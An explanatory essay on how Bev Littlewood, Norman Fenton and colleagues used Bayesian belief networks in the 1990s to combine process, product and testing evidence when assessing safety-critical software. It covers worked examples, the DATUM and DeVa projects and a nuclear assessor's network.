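# Bev Littlewood and Norman Fenton on Bayesian networks for combining dependability evidence

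## Why testing alone was not enough, and how the collaboration began

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, with tables of probabilities behind it. A computer can use the network to work out how evidence about one quantity should change beliefs about the rest. In the 1990s, researchers around the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, tried to use such networks to judge safety-critical software, whose failure can kill people, such as programs that shut down nuclear reactors or fly aircraft. A regulator has to accept or refuse such a program before it enters service, usually from a mixture of evidence about how a company built it, what inspectors found in the code and how it did in tests. The researchers wanted to combine this evidence in a way that others could check.

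Bev Littlewood, a statistician, founded the Centre in 1983 and directed it until 2003. His staff profile at City, University of London lists work on software reliability going back to a 1973 paper with J. L. Verrall, which offered a Bayesian model of how a program's reliability grows. From 1990 to 2005 he also sat on the UK's Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee, where he took part in the debate over the first software-based protection system for a British power reactor. Norman Fenton came from software metrics, the measurement of programs and the projects that produce them. His 1991 textbook *Software Metrics* sorted the things worth measuring into products, processes and resources, and Littlewood wrote its chapter on reliability. Martin Neil published with Littlewood in 1995 on the uncertainty of software-intensive systems. He was at South Bank University when he wrote with Littlewood and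 Fenton in 1996, and had moved to the Centre by 1998.

### Design faults and the probability of failure

A system is dependable if relying on the service it delivers is justified. Dependability includes reliability and safety, and the right measure of it depends on what the system does. Flight controls work continuously, so engineers measure their failures per hour. A reactor protection system has to act only when something goes wrong, so engineers measure its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when called upon.

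Engineers had long experience of such numbers for hardware. Valves and relays wear out at rates that engineers can measure, and a designer who wants more reliability can often install a spare. Software does not wear out. It fails because of design faults, which are mistakes that somebody made in specifying or writing it, and an identical spare contains the same mistakes. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety*, pointed out a further difficulty with testing software. Physical devices mostly behave continuously, so a test under one set of conditions is a fair guide to similar conditions, and testers can save time by making the conditions harsher. Testers cannot rely on either shortcut with software.

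Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argued that "systematic" failures need probabilities as much as "random" ones do. A faulty program fails every time it meets the input that triggers the fault, but nobody knows when that input will next occur, so the time of the next failure is uncertain. Some engineers concluded that probability does not apply to software at all because the same input always causes the same failure. Littlewood thought this confused the fault with the failure.

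### What a clean test can show

Suppose a system has pfd p, and testers put it through n demands that mirror real operation and are independent of one another. The chance of surviving one demand is 1 − p, so the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 or worse has at most a 1% chance of getting through 4,603 demands without a failure, since ln(0.01)/ln(0.999) is about 4,603. If it does get through, a classical statistician will claim 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the number of failure-free demands needed to support a target pfd of p is roughly 4.6/p. A target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands, and each further tenfold reduction in the target takes ten times as many.

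Littlewood preferred a Bayesian version of the argument. It rests on Bayes' theorem:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

P(A) is the prior, the probability of A before observing B, and P(A | B) is the posterior, the probability of A after observing B. *Applying Bayesian Belief Networks to System Dependability Assessment* (Neil, Littlewood and Fenton, 1996) illustrates Bayes' theorem with a colleague who is late for work. The prior probability that the London Underground has broken down is 0.3. The probability that the colleague is late is 0.615 if there is a breakdown, and 0.2755 overall. Given that the colleague is late, the probability of a breakdown rises to 0.615 × 0.3 / 0.2755, or about 0.67.

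For software, the unknown is the pfd itself. An assessor might start with a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. After n demands without failure, the assessor's probability that the pfd is below p₀ is then 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹. For a pfd of 1 in 1,000, this reaches 99% at 4,602 demands, one fewer than before. Confidence is now the probability that the assessor gives to the claim itself, whereas the classical figure describes how often the method would yield a correct bound.

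The Bayesian version also takes into account what the assessor knew before the test. Strigini and Fenton complained that classical inference gives the same bound to a program by the best developers on the market and one by unskilled amateurs if both pass the same tests. They drew invented but plausible curves to show how much prior knowledge could matter. A product of a mediocre process began with a 21% risk of a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, and passing 10,000 tests cut the risk to 5%. A product of a better process began at 5% and ended at 1%. On those curves, the better process lowered the risk about as much as the 10,000 tests did, but an assessor could rely on this only if someone could justify the curves.

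All of this assumes that the outcome of each demand is independent of the others and that the pfd stays constant. Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor criticized the model on these grounds in 2022. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) conceded that the assumptions sometimes fail, but thought they were reasonable for reactor protection because a year may pass between demands.

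### From modest targets to ultra-high ones

A nuclear utility can run a few thousand simulated demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used arithmetic to show how quickly testing becomes infeasible as targets get stricter. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours. Formally, that figure excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that if it came from a risk analysis, it had to cover every cause of failure.

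They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer with no prior opinion about it. The probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so the program has an even chance of running for as long again. For even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours, the observer would have to watch 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation, which is more than 100,000 years on a single machine. A strong prior would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on the prior. In their example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours, but will test for only 10³, must more or less believe in the 10⁶ figure before the test starts.

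Even a developer's perfect track record gives only limited support for such a belief. Suppose that n earlier projects have used a method and all n met their targets. For someone who starts from ignorance, the expected probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 6/7, which leaves a one in seven chance of failure. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that all the projects are alike and that somebody has established that the earlier ones succeeded.

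Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining the two kinds of evidence, using the belief supported by a good process record as the prior for the test results. An assessor would end up more confident than with either kind alone, and could show how they reached that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought formal work on combining evidence might help to certify only slightly higher levels of dependability than was then possible. That seems to be the most anyone could hope for from the networks at ultra-high levels, though there was more to gain at the nuclear industry's modest levels.

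### When the system fails its test

The nuclear case raised the awkward question of how long to retest software after repairing a fault. A utility had offered its regulator a statistical demonstration, separate from the licensing process, that its reactor protection software met a pfd of 1 in 1,000. The software was to face 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. If it failed one, the utility would have to repair the fault and test again, since nobody would license software with a known fault.

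One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test. This gave no credit for the successes before the failure, but it also ignored the failure itself, so a system allowed to retake the test indefinitely would eventually pass whatever its pfd. Littlewood and Wright looked for a rule that took the failure into account in *Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1995), and gave a fuller treatment in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997).

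With a uniform prior, the posterior depends only on how many demands the system has faced and how many it has failed. One failure raises the total number of demands needed from 4,602 to 6,635. If the failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system must handle 5,635 more without failure, which is a harder test than the original, compared with 2,635 more if it comes on demand 4,000.

Littlewood and Wright were uneasy about that second case, in which a failure leads to a shorter test, and about the target itself. Being 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is above that by any amount, and a regulator mostly wants to know whether the system will work when needed over some future period. So they tried a target that set the probability of no failures in a given number of future demands. The table compares the two targets, with the second set at roughly 99% for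 the next 46 demands so that both start from the same point.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for about 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the prediction target, even a failure on the last demand of the first test leads to a second test of 4,627 demands, slightly longer than the first. Both rules assume that the repair leaves the pfd unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair lowers the pfd, but optimistic if it raises it. A botched repair can make the software worse by any amount, a problem that Littlewood and Wright left open.

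### Reliability and metrics in one volume

The formula for track records came from Littlewood's chapter "Limits to evaluation of software dependability" in *Software reliability and metrics* (Fenton and Littlewood, 1991). He and Fenton edited the book, which collects the proceedings of the Centre for Software Reliability's seventh workshop, held at Garmisch-Partenkirchen in Germany in September 1990. The Centre's catalogue, *Items Published for CSR*, lists the topics. Many concern measurement and management, including metrics programmes in industry, cost estimation, productivity, quality assurance in Japan and a toolkit for teaching metrics. Others concern dependability and the certification of software. Bayesian networks are not among them, so the book is not an early work on the method.

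The book brought together two fields. Reliability statisticians worked from failure times and could say a good deal about a program once it had run for long enough. Metrics specialists had data on code, effort and working methods much earlier, but little evidence of how those data related to failures in service. The limits described in Littlewood's chapter gave the statisticians a reason to want the metrics data.

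### The evidence, and who combines it

By 1996 the three had a list of what an assessor might draw on. Neil and colleagues named five kinds of evidence, the first three of which match the headings in Fenton's textbook:

- Development process: whether the developers followed good project and quality management and a defined life cycle.
- Product: specifications, designs, test plans and measurements of them.
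- Resources: the skill of the people, and whether their methods and tools could handle the problem.
- Operating environment: a lax safety culture or poor training, for instance, can undermine a sound system.
- Analogy: the record of similar systems, or of the same developer on similar work.

Process evidence in the broad sense also includes the resources, since both concern how the system was built. The paper does not list test results separately, though elsewhere it treats them as the usual basis for assessment before deployment.

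Neil and colleagues complained that safety standards specified which practices developers should follow but gave assessors almost no guidance on what to conclude from the combined results. Their main example was IEC 65A, a draft international standard. It defined safety levels for a whole system as ranges of probability, with the top level between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. For the system's software, it used only the words "very high", "high", "medium" and "low". An expert had to use judgement to relate these words to the probabilities, and the standard neither required an explanation of the reasoning nor provided a way to check it.

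Fenton and Neil looked at more than 250 standards. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* (1998), they compared a British defence standard for safety-critical software with the British standard for pushchairs. Of the software standard's 115 requirements, 88 concerned process, 13 resources and 14 the internal properties of the product. None concerned how the finished software behaves in use. All 28 pushchair requirements concerned the product, and 11 of them concerned its behaviour in use. Under IEC 1508, the successor to IEC 65A, assessors still had to combine the evidence in their heads.

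How far this matters depends on how good the experts' judgement is. Strigini and Fenton cited psychological research showing that people trust engineering judgement more than they should. Littlewood saw evidence on both sides. The service record of recent airliners had borne out the engineers who vouched for them, but the Ariane 5 rocket had failed even though its engineers were no less competent. The assessment of the Sizewell B reactor's protection system depended on such judgement. The experts had evidence from the production process, extensive testing and a very large computer-aided analysis of the code. They agreed informally that this evidence supported a pfd of 1 in 1,000, but not the 1 in 10,000 originally required, and a fresh look at the plant's wider safety case found 1 in 1,000 to be enough. They may well have been right, but outsiders had no calculation they could check.

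### The projects

DATUM, the first project to address how to combine evidence, ran from January 1993 to July 1996, according to the Centre's project page (Centre for Software Reliability, *DATUM*). The British government funded it with £477,000, of which the Centre received £196,000. Fenton was the Centre's contact, and the partners included Lloyd's Register of Shipping. The project took a Bayesian approach. Its main account, *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1998), came out two years after it ended.

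Two European projects overlapped with the end of DATUM or followed it. SERENE, which aimed to build a method and a software tool for safety arguments, began in June 1996. The Centre for Software Reliability's *SERENE* lists Fenton, Neil, Julia Galliers and Lorenzo Strigini as the project's staff there, but not Littlewood. Littlewood and Wright were issuing reports under the second project, DeVa, by 1996. Littlewood, Fenton and Neil worked together again under DeVa on *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1997), which they wrote with the nuclear safety assessor Pierre-Jacques Courtois.

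## How a Bayesian network combines process, product and testing evidence

In DATUM, Fenton and colleagues first had to choose a way to represent uncertainty. They also set out to build a framework that could represent a whole argument about a system's dependability, and to work out how much confidence particular kinds of extra evidence can add.

### Why the team chose Bayesian probability

The team compared Bayesian probability with several rivals, including fuzzy logic and Dempster-Shafer theory. Fuzzy logic allows a statement such as "the staff are skilled" to be partly true. Dempster-Shafer theory allows evidence to support a claim to some degree without the remainder counting against it. For example, if an inspector's report gives 0.9 support to the claim that a program is free of a certain kind of fault, the other 0.1 can stay uncommitted, whereas in probability theory it has to go to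 the claim being false. The team liked this feature because it seemed to suit evidence too weak to support a full statistical model.

Their main objection concerned what happens when an assessor combines two pieces of evidence. If two reports support the same claim with strengths p₁ and p₂, Dempster's rule gives the combined support as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two reports at 0.9 each therefore give 0.99. If both inspectors relied on the same flawed analysis tool, the second report adds very little, but the formula gives the same result. The team found nothing in the theory to account for such dependence, and they considered the resulting over-optimism a serious danger in safety work. They also wanted guidance on how to act under uncertainty. Bayesian probability comes with a theory of decisions, and they thought neither rival yet had anything comparable.

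Glenn Shafer, the statistician who built the theory on Arthur Dempster's work, had heard the complaint about dependence from other critics. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) replied that his rule had always required distinct bodies of evidence, so anyone who applies it to overlapping reports is misusing it. He added that Bayesians also need an intuitive judgement of independence before they update on a new fact, and cannot get it from their mathematics. In a 1984 paper that an artificial intelligence conference rejected, he showed by example that dependent evidence can sometimes be re-sorted into independent items. Decision-making was also less of a gap than the team supposed. Shafer had drafted a proposal for it in 1982, though it stayed unpublished until 2016, and Jean-Yves Jaffray had been developing a more sophisticated one since the late 1980s.

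Later work also supplied some of the missing tools. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, introduced a "cautious rule" for reliable sources that may overlap. Combining evidence with itself under this rule changes nothing, so two copies of the same 0.9 report give 0.9. Pichon (2024) presented a way to directly specify the dependence between simple pieces of evidence.

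Shafer seems right that an assessor who forgets about the shared tool will be overconfident with either method. But once someone remembers the tool, a Bayesian network has an obvious way to represent it, as a node with arrows to both reports. For a team whose evidence had many common causes, such as the same staff writing both the code and the tests, that was a good practical reason to choose Bayes in the 1990s.

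### Eight variables and their tables

Fenton and colleagues drew a small network for software reliability to show how such networks work. Its eight nodes are staff experience, problem complexity, use of formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software), coders' performance, code complexity, the number of latent faults, operational usage and reliability. An arrow from one node to another means the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. Staff experience, problem complexity and formal methods affect the coders' performance, which affects the number of latent faults. Faults and usage together affect reliability. Reliability here must mean something like freedom from failure over a period, since heavier use gives the faults more chances to cause failures.

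The arrows often run from cause to effect, but Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini (1995) pointed out in *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* that an arrow can represent any statistical link. An expert may find it easier to estimate the probability that a faulty module fails an inspection than the probability that a module is faulty given that it failed one. The Bayesian network software can calculate either from the other with the help of a prior.

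Each node has a node probability table (NPT). For a node with no incoming arrows, the table lists the prior probabilities of its values. For any other node, it lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values, a parent being a node from which an arrow arrives. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. Fenton and colleagues include code complexity in the diagram but do not discuss it. For the other seven variables, with S for staff experience, C for problem complexity, M for formal methods, Q for coders' performance, F for latent faults, U for usage and R for reliability, the links they describe give

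P(S, C, M, Q, F, U, R) = P(S) P(C) P(M) P(Q | S, C, M) P(F | Q) P(U) P(R | F, U)

This factorisation greatly reduces the number of probabilities people have to supply. If each of the seven variables has three possible values, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and describing them directly would take 2,186 independent numbers, compared with only 86 for the seven tables.

The saving comes from the missing arrows, each of which is an assumption about the world. No arrow runs from staff experience to reliability, so the two are conditionally independent once the number of faults and the usage are known exactly. Someone could dispute this, because experienced programmers might leave as many faults as novices but more obscure ones, which rarely cause failures. The network would then need another arrow or a node for the size of the faults. Delic and colleagues warned that people find it relatively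 easy to choose nodes and arrows but may not see what their choices imply mathematically.

### Reasoning forwards and backwards

The only table that Fenton and colleagues printed is the one for reliability. It gives these chances that reliability is low:

| Operational usage | Few latent faults | Medium number | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

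Suppose usage is medium. The calculation also needs a prior for the number of faults, which the paper does not supply, so take an invented one: 0.5 for few, 0.3 for a medium number and 0.2 for many. Forward inference, from causes to effects, gives the chance of low reliability as

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.29

If the system goes into service and its reliability turns out to be low, backward inference uses Bayes' theorem to revise the belief about faults. The probability of many faults and low reliability together was 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the overall probability of low reliability was 0.29, so the probability of many faults rises from 0.20 to 0.10/0.29, or about 0.34.

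The revised fault estimate also changes the estimate of staff experience, further up the network. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of the staff being experienced is 0.7 if there are few faults, 0.5 if there is a medium number and 0.3 if there are many. The overall chance was 0.56 before anyone saw the system in service, and it falls to 0.50 once reliability proves low. This change is much smaller than the one for faults because staff experience is only weakly related to the fault count, which is itself still uncertain.

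If usage had been low, the same poor reliability would have raised the chance of many faults to 0.42, because light use is a less likely explanation for the failures.

The bottom row of the table looks wrong. At high usage, it makes low reliability more likely with few faults (0.5) than with a medium number (0.3). With the same prior, an assessor who saw a heavily used system perform badly would become slightly more confident that it had few faults, going from 0.50 to 0.52. Two columns were probably swapped. Switching them back gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as the number of faults rises, and the belief in few faults falls to 0.34, as expected. The mistake did no harm because the example was only an illustration, but six authors and their referees missed it in a table with nine columns. In a real safety case, it could have reassured assessors about a system that had performed badly.

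### Where the evidence goes

An assessor can use process evidence in two ways. The first is to give it its own nodes, as in the eight-node network, and enter known facts, such as that the staff are experienced, that they used formal methods and that the problem was simple. The second is to leave it out of the diagram and use records of similar projects to set the priors. This avoids having to say exactly how much experience reduces faults, but it works only if the new project resembles the old ones.

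Neil and colleagues used the first approach in two templates that an assessor could adapt. The correctness template starts with the quality of the design work and reviews. Review quality depends on capable staff, supporting technology and customer involvement, and pressure on resources can harm both reviews and design. The reliability template also includes consequences of poor reliability, such as frequent maintenance and long periods out of service. These help with diagnosis only if the network allows for other explanations, such as badly trained users, who can cause a lot of downtime even when the system is sound.

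Product evidence often works like a medical test. In an example by Delic and colleagues, 3% of modules contain a certain bug. An inspection flags 87% of the modules that have the bug and 1% of those that do not. A flag raises the chance of the bug from 3% to about 73%, and a clean inspection lowers it to 0.4%. Other product evidence depends more on the person who reports it. A network in Strigini and Fenton has separate nodes for the actual complexity of a problem, the assessor's estimate of it and the assessor's skill, so it can give less weight to a weak assessor's estimate.

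The probabilities in the tables can come from experts or data. DATUM's researchers gathered published figures on fault densities and the effects of formal methods for assessors who had no records of their own. Good data were scarce, though, so many of the probabilities had to come from judgement.

### Adding test results

The eight-node example has no node for testing, but adding one is simple. In SHIP, a separate European project, Delic and colleagues built a network with arrows from a node for the pfd to the outcomes of tests. The tables for those outcomes can be filled in without expert opinion, using the formula for the probability of surviving a run of independent demands.

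They allowed the pfd only six values and began by treating them as equally likely, at about 17% each. A test of 5,000 demands without a failure then changes the probabilities as follows:

| Value of the pfd | Chance of passing 5,000 demands | Probability after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.995 | 28% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.951 | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.607 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.2% |
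| 1 in 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The test almost rules out the two worst values and barely distinguishes between the three best. The 28% for perfect software depends heavily on the choice of six values and equal priors. Leaving out values above 1 in 100 was also a strong assumption, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

Delic and colleagues' larger example combined all three kinds of evidence in a fictional company's safety case. Records of past projects supplied priors for the number of faults in a new program, the share that debugging would find and the size of each fault. A fault's size was its chance of causing a failure on a given demand. The faults left at delivery and their sizes determined the pfd, which determined the chance of passing an acceptance test of 50,000 demands. Delic and colleagues filled the probability tables using programs from a series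 of academic experiments and some estimates that they admitted were naive.

Before any testing, the expected pfd was about 2 in 10,000, and the program had a 12% chance of missing a target of 1 in 1,000. It had a 28% chance of failing its acceptance test. Once it passed, the expected pfd fell to about 8 in 10 million, and the chance of missing the target fell to almost zero. Finding and fixing two faults during debugging, about as many as expected, lowered the expected pfd by only a further 5%.

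Delic and colleagues concluded that enough testing gives much stronger evidence than the process does. This is unsurprising for the target of 1 in 1,000, since 50,000 demands are more than ten times what a uniform prior would require. But someone with a uniform prior would put the expected pfd at about 2 in 100,000 after the same test, roughly 25 times the network's figure. That difference comes entirely from the prior, so the network's lower figure relies on how well a set of academic programs represents the company's work.

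The model's prior also allowed for at most 16 faults, so a team that found and fixed 16 would have to conclude that the program was now fault-free, when most engineers would conclude that it was terrible. Delic and colleagues accepted this because nobody in their sample had found more than eight, and a company that did would presumably stop and rework the program. A regulator who saw only the final probability could not know about the problem.

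### The trial with Lloyd's Register

DATUM tried the method on real assessments in a case study with Lloyd's Register. Assessors worked with a Bayesian network specialist to turn their arguments about a system's dependability and safety into diagrams and tables. Fenton and colleagues reported that the assessors became better at describing and communicating their reasoning, and that the exercise improved the safety case. They also called the framework "highly popular" with experts.

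This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Fenton and colleagues did not say how many assessors took part or what the system was. The assessors felt that their arguments had become more accurate, but nobody checked this, and the authors gave no measure of the improvement. They reported no comparison with assessors who worked in the usual way, so the benefit may have come from spending time with a specialist who asked careful questions. They also did not compare any of the networks' predictions with failures in service.

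Fenton and colleagues stressed one benefit most: a network makes the assumptions behind an assessment visible and open to audit. This claim is easier to accept because it does not depend on the predictions being right. A network can also expose inconsistent beliefs. In one example from Delic and colleagues, an expert is 70% sure that a program is perfect and spreads the other 30% over the five non-zero values of the pfd, with 10% on the lowest and 5% on each of the rest. These beliefs imply a 12% chance of at least one failure in 5,000 tests. If that seems far too high, the expert needs to rethink either the 70% or how the other 30% is spread.

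However, an audit helps only if somebody carries it out. Delic and colleagues feared that a neat diagram would lead people to overlook the details behind it, and that assessors would stop at the first network that supported the conclusion they wanted. Fenton and colleagues conceded that the predictions "still cannot be validated without operational testing". For the most demanding targets, nobody can run enough tests, so an auditor could check every assumption in a network and still not know whether its final figure was right.

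## Building a network with a nuclear safety assessor

The DeVa project ran from January 1996 to January 1999. Unlike the trial with Lloyd's Register, which left almost no numbers, it produced two reports full of them, so an outsider can check much of what its researchers built.

The Centre for Software Reliability's *DeVa* (2004) names Littlewood as principal investigator, with Fenton, Strigini and David Wright as the other City staff. Those four wrote the first report in 1997 with Neil and Courtois. *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) then presented a first complete version of the network. Wright and Courtois were again co-authors, but Fenton and Neil were not.

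Courtois worked at AV Nuclear in Brussels. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists AIB-Vinçotte Nucléaire, apparently the same organisation, as DeVa's subcontractor on certification and licensing. The authors do not name the assessor whose beliefs went into the network, but it was almost certainly Courtois. Even the co-authors did not know which plants and manufacturers the assessor's experience came from.

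### One stage of a longer process

An independent assessor works for a safety authority and recommends whether a plant's operator, the licensee, may use a manufacturer's system. The DeVa network concerned the most critical systems, such as those that shut down a reactor. Developers of these systems produce five documents in turn: the system requirements, a computer system specification, a software specification, the code and a record of internal tests. In the 1997 report, Fenton and colleagues modelled only the step from the system requirements to the computer system specification, which divides the safety functions between hardware and software and must show that the design has enough redundancy.

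The network's goal was to judge whether this specification was adequate for safety. The answer could take five values:

- Awful: the document clearly has safety problems.
- Unsatisfactory: there seem to be problems, but they are hard to pin down.
- OK: there are probably no problems, but poor presentation makes this hard to confirm.
- Good: there are no problems, and the presentation makes this apparent.
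- Wonderful: the presentation is very clear, and the absence of problems is obvious.

The values describe both whether the specification has problems and how easily a reader can tell, so they do not form a simple scale from worst to best.

The network had no variable for the pfd or for tests of the finished software, so it could not support a claim such as a pfd below 1 in 1,000. The authors hoped it would become part of a larger model, but they thought a full network for a nuclear system was impractical in the time they had.

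### Three clusters of evidence

The completed network had 28 variables. The assessor would normally enter values for 15 of them and infer the rest. Many of the 15 were judgements, such as the designers' reputation or the commercial pressure on the manufacturer.

Nine variables concerned the requirements document. The central variable was the document's overall quality, which had arrows to four more specific qualities, such as whether the writers had foreseen the ways the plant could fail. Each of these had an arrow to a report that the assessor could read and grade. Fenton and colleagues compared the central variable to general intelligence, which nobody observes directly but which helps explain why someone does well on several different tests.

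Thirteen variables concerned the design process, including the designers' record, the difficulty of the problem, the resources and the use of design guidelines. The manufacturer reports how much it spent on the work, but the assessor was sceptical of this figure because a company under pressure may exaggerate. The diagram therefore made the true adequacy of the resources depend on both the reported figure and the pressure on the company.

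The last six concerned the specification itself and the checks on it by the manufacturer, the licensee and the safety authority. The assessor expected the manufacturer's verification reports to look reasonably good whatever had happened, so the network used separate variables for how good the verification looked and how good it was. The licensee's verification also had a variable for its quality, but the authority's hazard analysis did not, because the authors thought it too convoluted to have assessors grade themselves. This kept the diagram simpler but left out the possibility that the authority's team had done a poor job.

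### Filling the tables

The assessor could fill in most of the small tables directly. For several variables, the assessor started with frequencies from past safety cases and corrected them for oddities in the small sample. Fenton and colleagues accepted this as a first attempt, but warned that it was open to well-known biases.

Interpolation saved some work. One table gave the chances that the licensee's verification would leave no issues, a few or many, depending on its own quality and the specification's adequacy. For low-quality verification, the assessor gave chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 if the specification was awful, and 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 if it was OK. The column for "unsatisfactory" lay 15% of the way from the first set to the second. Its chance of no issues was therefore

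0.1 + 0.15 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.22

The same 15% served for the other two levels of verification quality.

The table for the performance of the design process was much harder to fill in. This variable had five parents: the quality of the requirements, the designers' past competence, the complexity of the problem, the adequacy of the resources and the benefit from design guidelines. Fenton and colleagues gave the size of the table as 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 810 entries. Each column of five must add up to 1, which leaves 648 independent numbers. In their list of variables, however, two of the parents have only two values each, which would make it 540 entries and 432 independent numbers. Both versions are too large to fill in sensibly one cell at a time.

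An extra variable between the parents and the process would have split the table into smaller ones, but the assessor preferred to keep the diagram as it was. The team suggested other shortcuts. The assessor could rank the parents by influence, hold the weakest ones constant and fill in a smaller table first. The assessor could also order the combinations of parent values from worst to best, give probabilities for the extremes and interpolate between them, or merge some of the process's five values for a first pass. These methods helped, but the table was still unfinished when the 1997 report came out.

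Littlewood and colleagues completed the probability table by reducing the process node to three values: unsatisfactory, OK and good. That left 108 combinations of parent values and 216 independent probabilities. The assessor ranked resources and guidelines as the parents with the least influence. With both fixed at their most favourable values, only 27 columns remained, and the assessor filled these in by eye, comparing two or three at a time.

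The team then agreed on five rules for the two weak parents:

- Guidelines make no difference to good designers.
- Neither guidelines nor resources make any difference to designers of low competence.
- Resources matter more when the problem is more complex.
- Resources matter more than guidelines.
- The size of either effect does not depend on the quality of the requirements.

To turn these into numbers, they used a penalty k, which removes a fraction of the probability of the two better outcomes and gives it to "unsatisfactory":

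P′(OK) = (1 − k) × P(OK)

P′(good) = (1 − k) × P(good)

The penalties were as follows, with the one for inadequate resources first and the one for no benefit from guidelines second:

| Designers' past competence | Complex problem | Moderate problem | Simple problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Good | 0.3 and 0 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 |

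Suppose, using invented figures, that one of the 27 columns gives chances of 0.2 for unsatisfactory, 0.5 for OK and 0.3 for good. If average designers face a moderate problem with inadequate resources, k is 0.3 and the chances become 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21. If they also get no benefit from guidelines, the two penalties combine to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37, and the chance of an unsatisfactory process rises to about 0.50.

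This replaced 162 of the 216 numbers with a few penalties, but it required an assumption about which way the probabilities move, and Littlewood and colleagues admitted that their choice was somewhat arbitrary. The numbers also do not quite follow the rules, since both penalties are 0.1 for average designers with a simple problem, although resources were supposed to matter more.

### What came out in 1997

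Fenton and colleagues could test the network before the large table was complete by assuming fixed values for four of the five parents. They reported these percentages for the specification:

| Evidence | Awful | Unsatisfactory | OK | Good | Wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average designers, moderate problem | 7.1 | 28.6 | 50.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Manufacturer's verification also looks unsatisfactory | 4.4 | 57.1 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
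| Manufacturer's verification looks good instead | 7.3 | 17.9 | 57.5 | 16.0 | 1.3 |

Learning that the verification was unsatisfactory doubled the chance of an unsatisfactory specification, and the authors said that confidence had fallen, as one might expect. They did not comment on the first column, where evidence of poor verification made an awful specification less likely and evidence of good verification made it slightly more likely.

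This may be a mistake in a table, but the definitions allow another explanation. An awful specification has obvious problems, so a manufacturer might find it easier to check than an obscure one. Poor verification would then suggest a specification whose problems are hard to find. The combined chance of the two bad values rose, as it should, from about 36% to 61%.

Favourable evidence about the requirements lowered the 61% only to about 57%. Assuming good designers and a simple problem as well lowered it to 39%. The authors expected real process evidence to have a weaker effect, because an assessor would have to infer competence from reputation and past projects instead of knowing it.

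### A spike in the 1998 results

After filling every table, Littlewood and colleagues entered 15 complete sets of observations, ordered roughly from least to most favourable, and plotted the results. The curves should have fallen steadily, but one had a spike near the left, which they called an obvious "irregularity". At the second set of observations, the chance of an awful specification jumped from 14.8% to 46.1%.

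They explained that such a spike could reveal either an error in the tables or a surprising consequence of the expert's real beliefs, but did not say which this one was. Their printed figures suggest that it was the same oddity as in 1997. The main change at that step was in the manufacturer's verification, which went from looking unsatisfactory to looking good. This multiplied the odds of "awful" against "unsatisfactory" by about five, as it had in the 1997 results. The combined chance of a bad specification fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%.

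Two steps later, the licensee's verification went from many unresolved issues to none. The combined chance of a bad specification fell from 73% to 3%, even though the network still gave a 74% chance that the design process was unsatisfactory. That is a lot of weight to give a check by the company that wants the licence, although the assessor decides which of the issues raised are valid.

Design guidelines had almost no effect. Changing their reputed value from low to good, and then the manufacturer's claim to follow them from no to yes, moved each probability for the specification by less than 0.001. This was largely because the rules let guidelines affect the result only if the designers' competence was average, and the designers in these cases had a good reputation and several licensed systems behind them. Anyone who used this network would therefore give a strong manufacturer very little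 credit for following a standard such as IEC 880, which the paper gives as an example of such guidelines. Much of what safety standards require is process evidence of this kind, so it would have been useful to know whether other assessors agreed.

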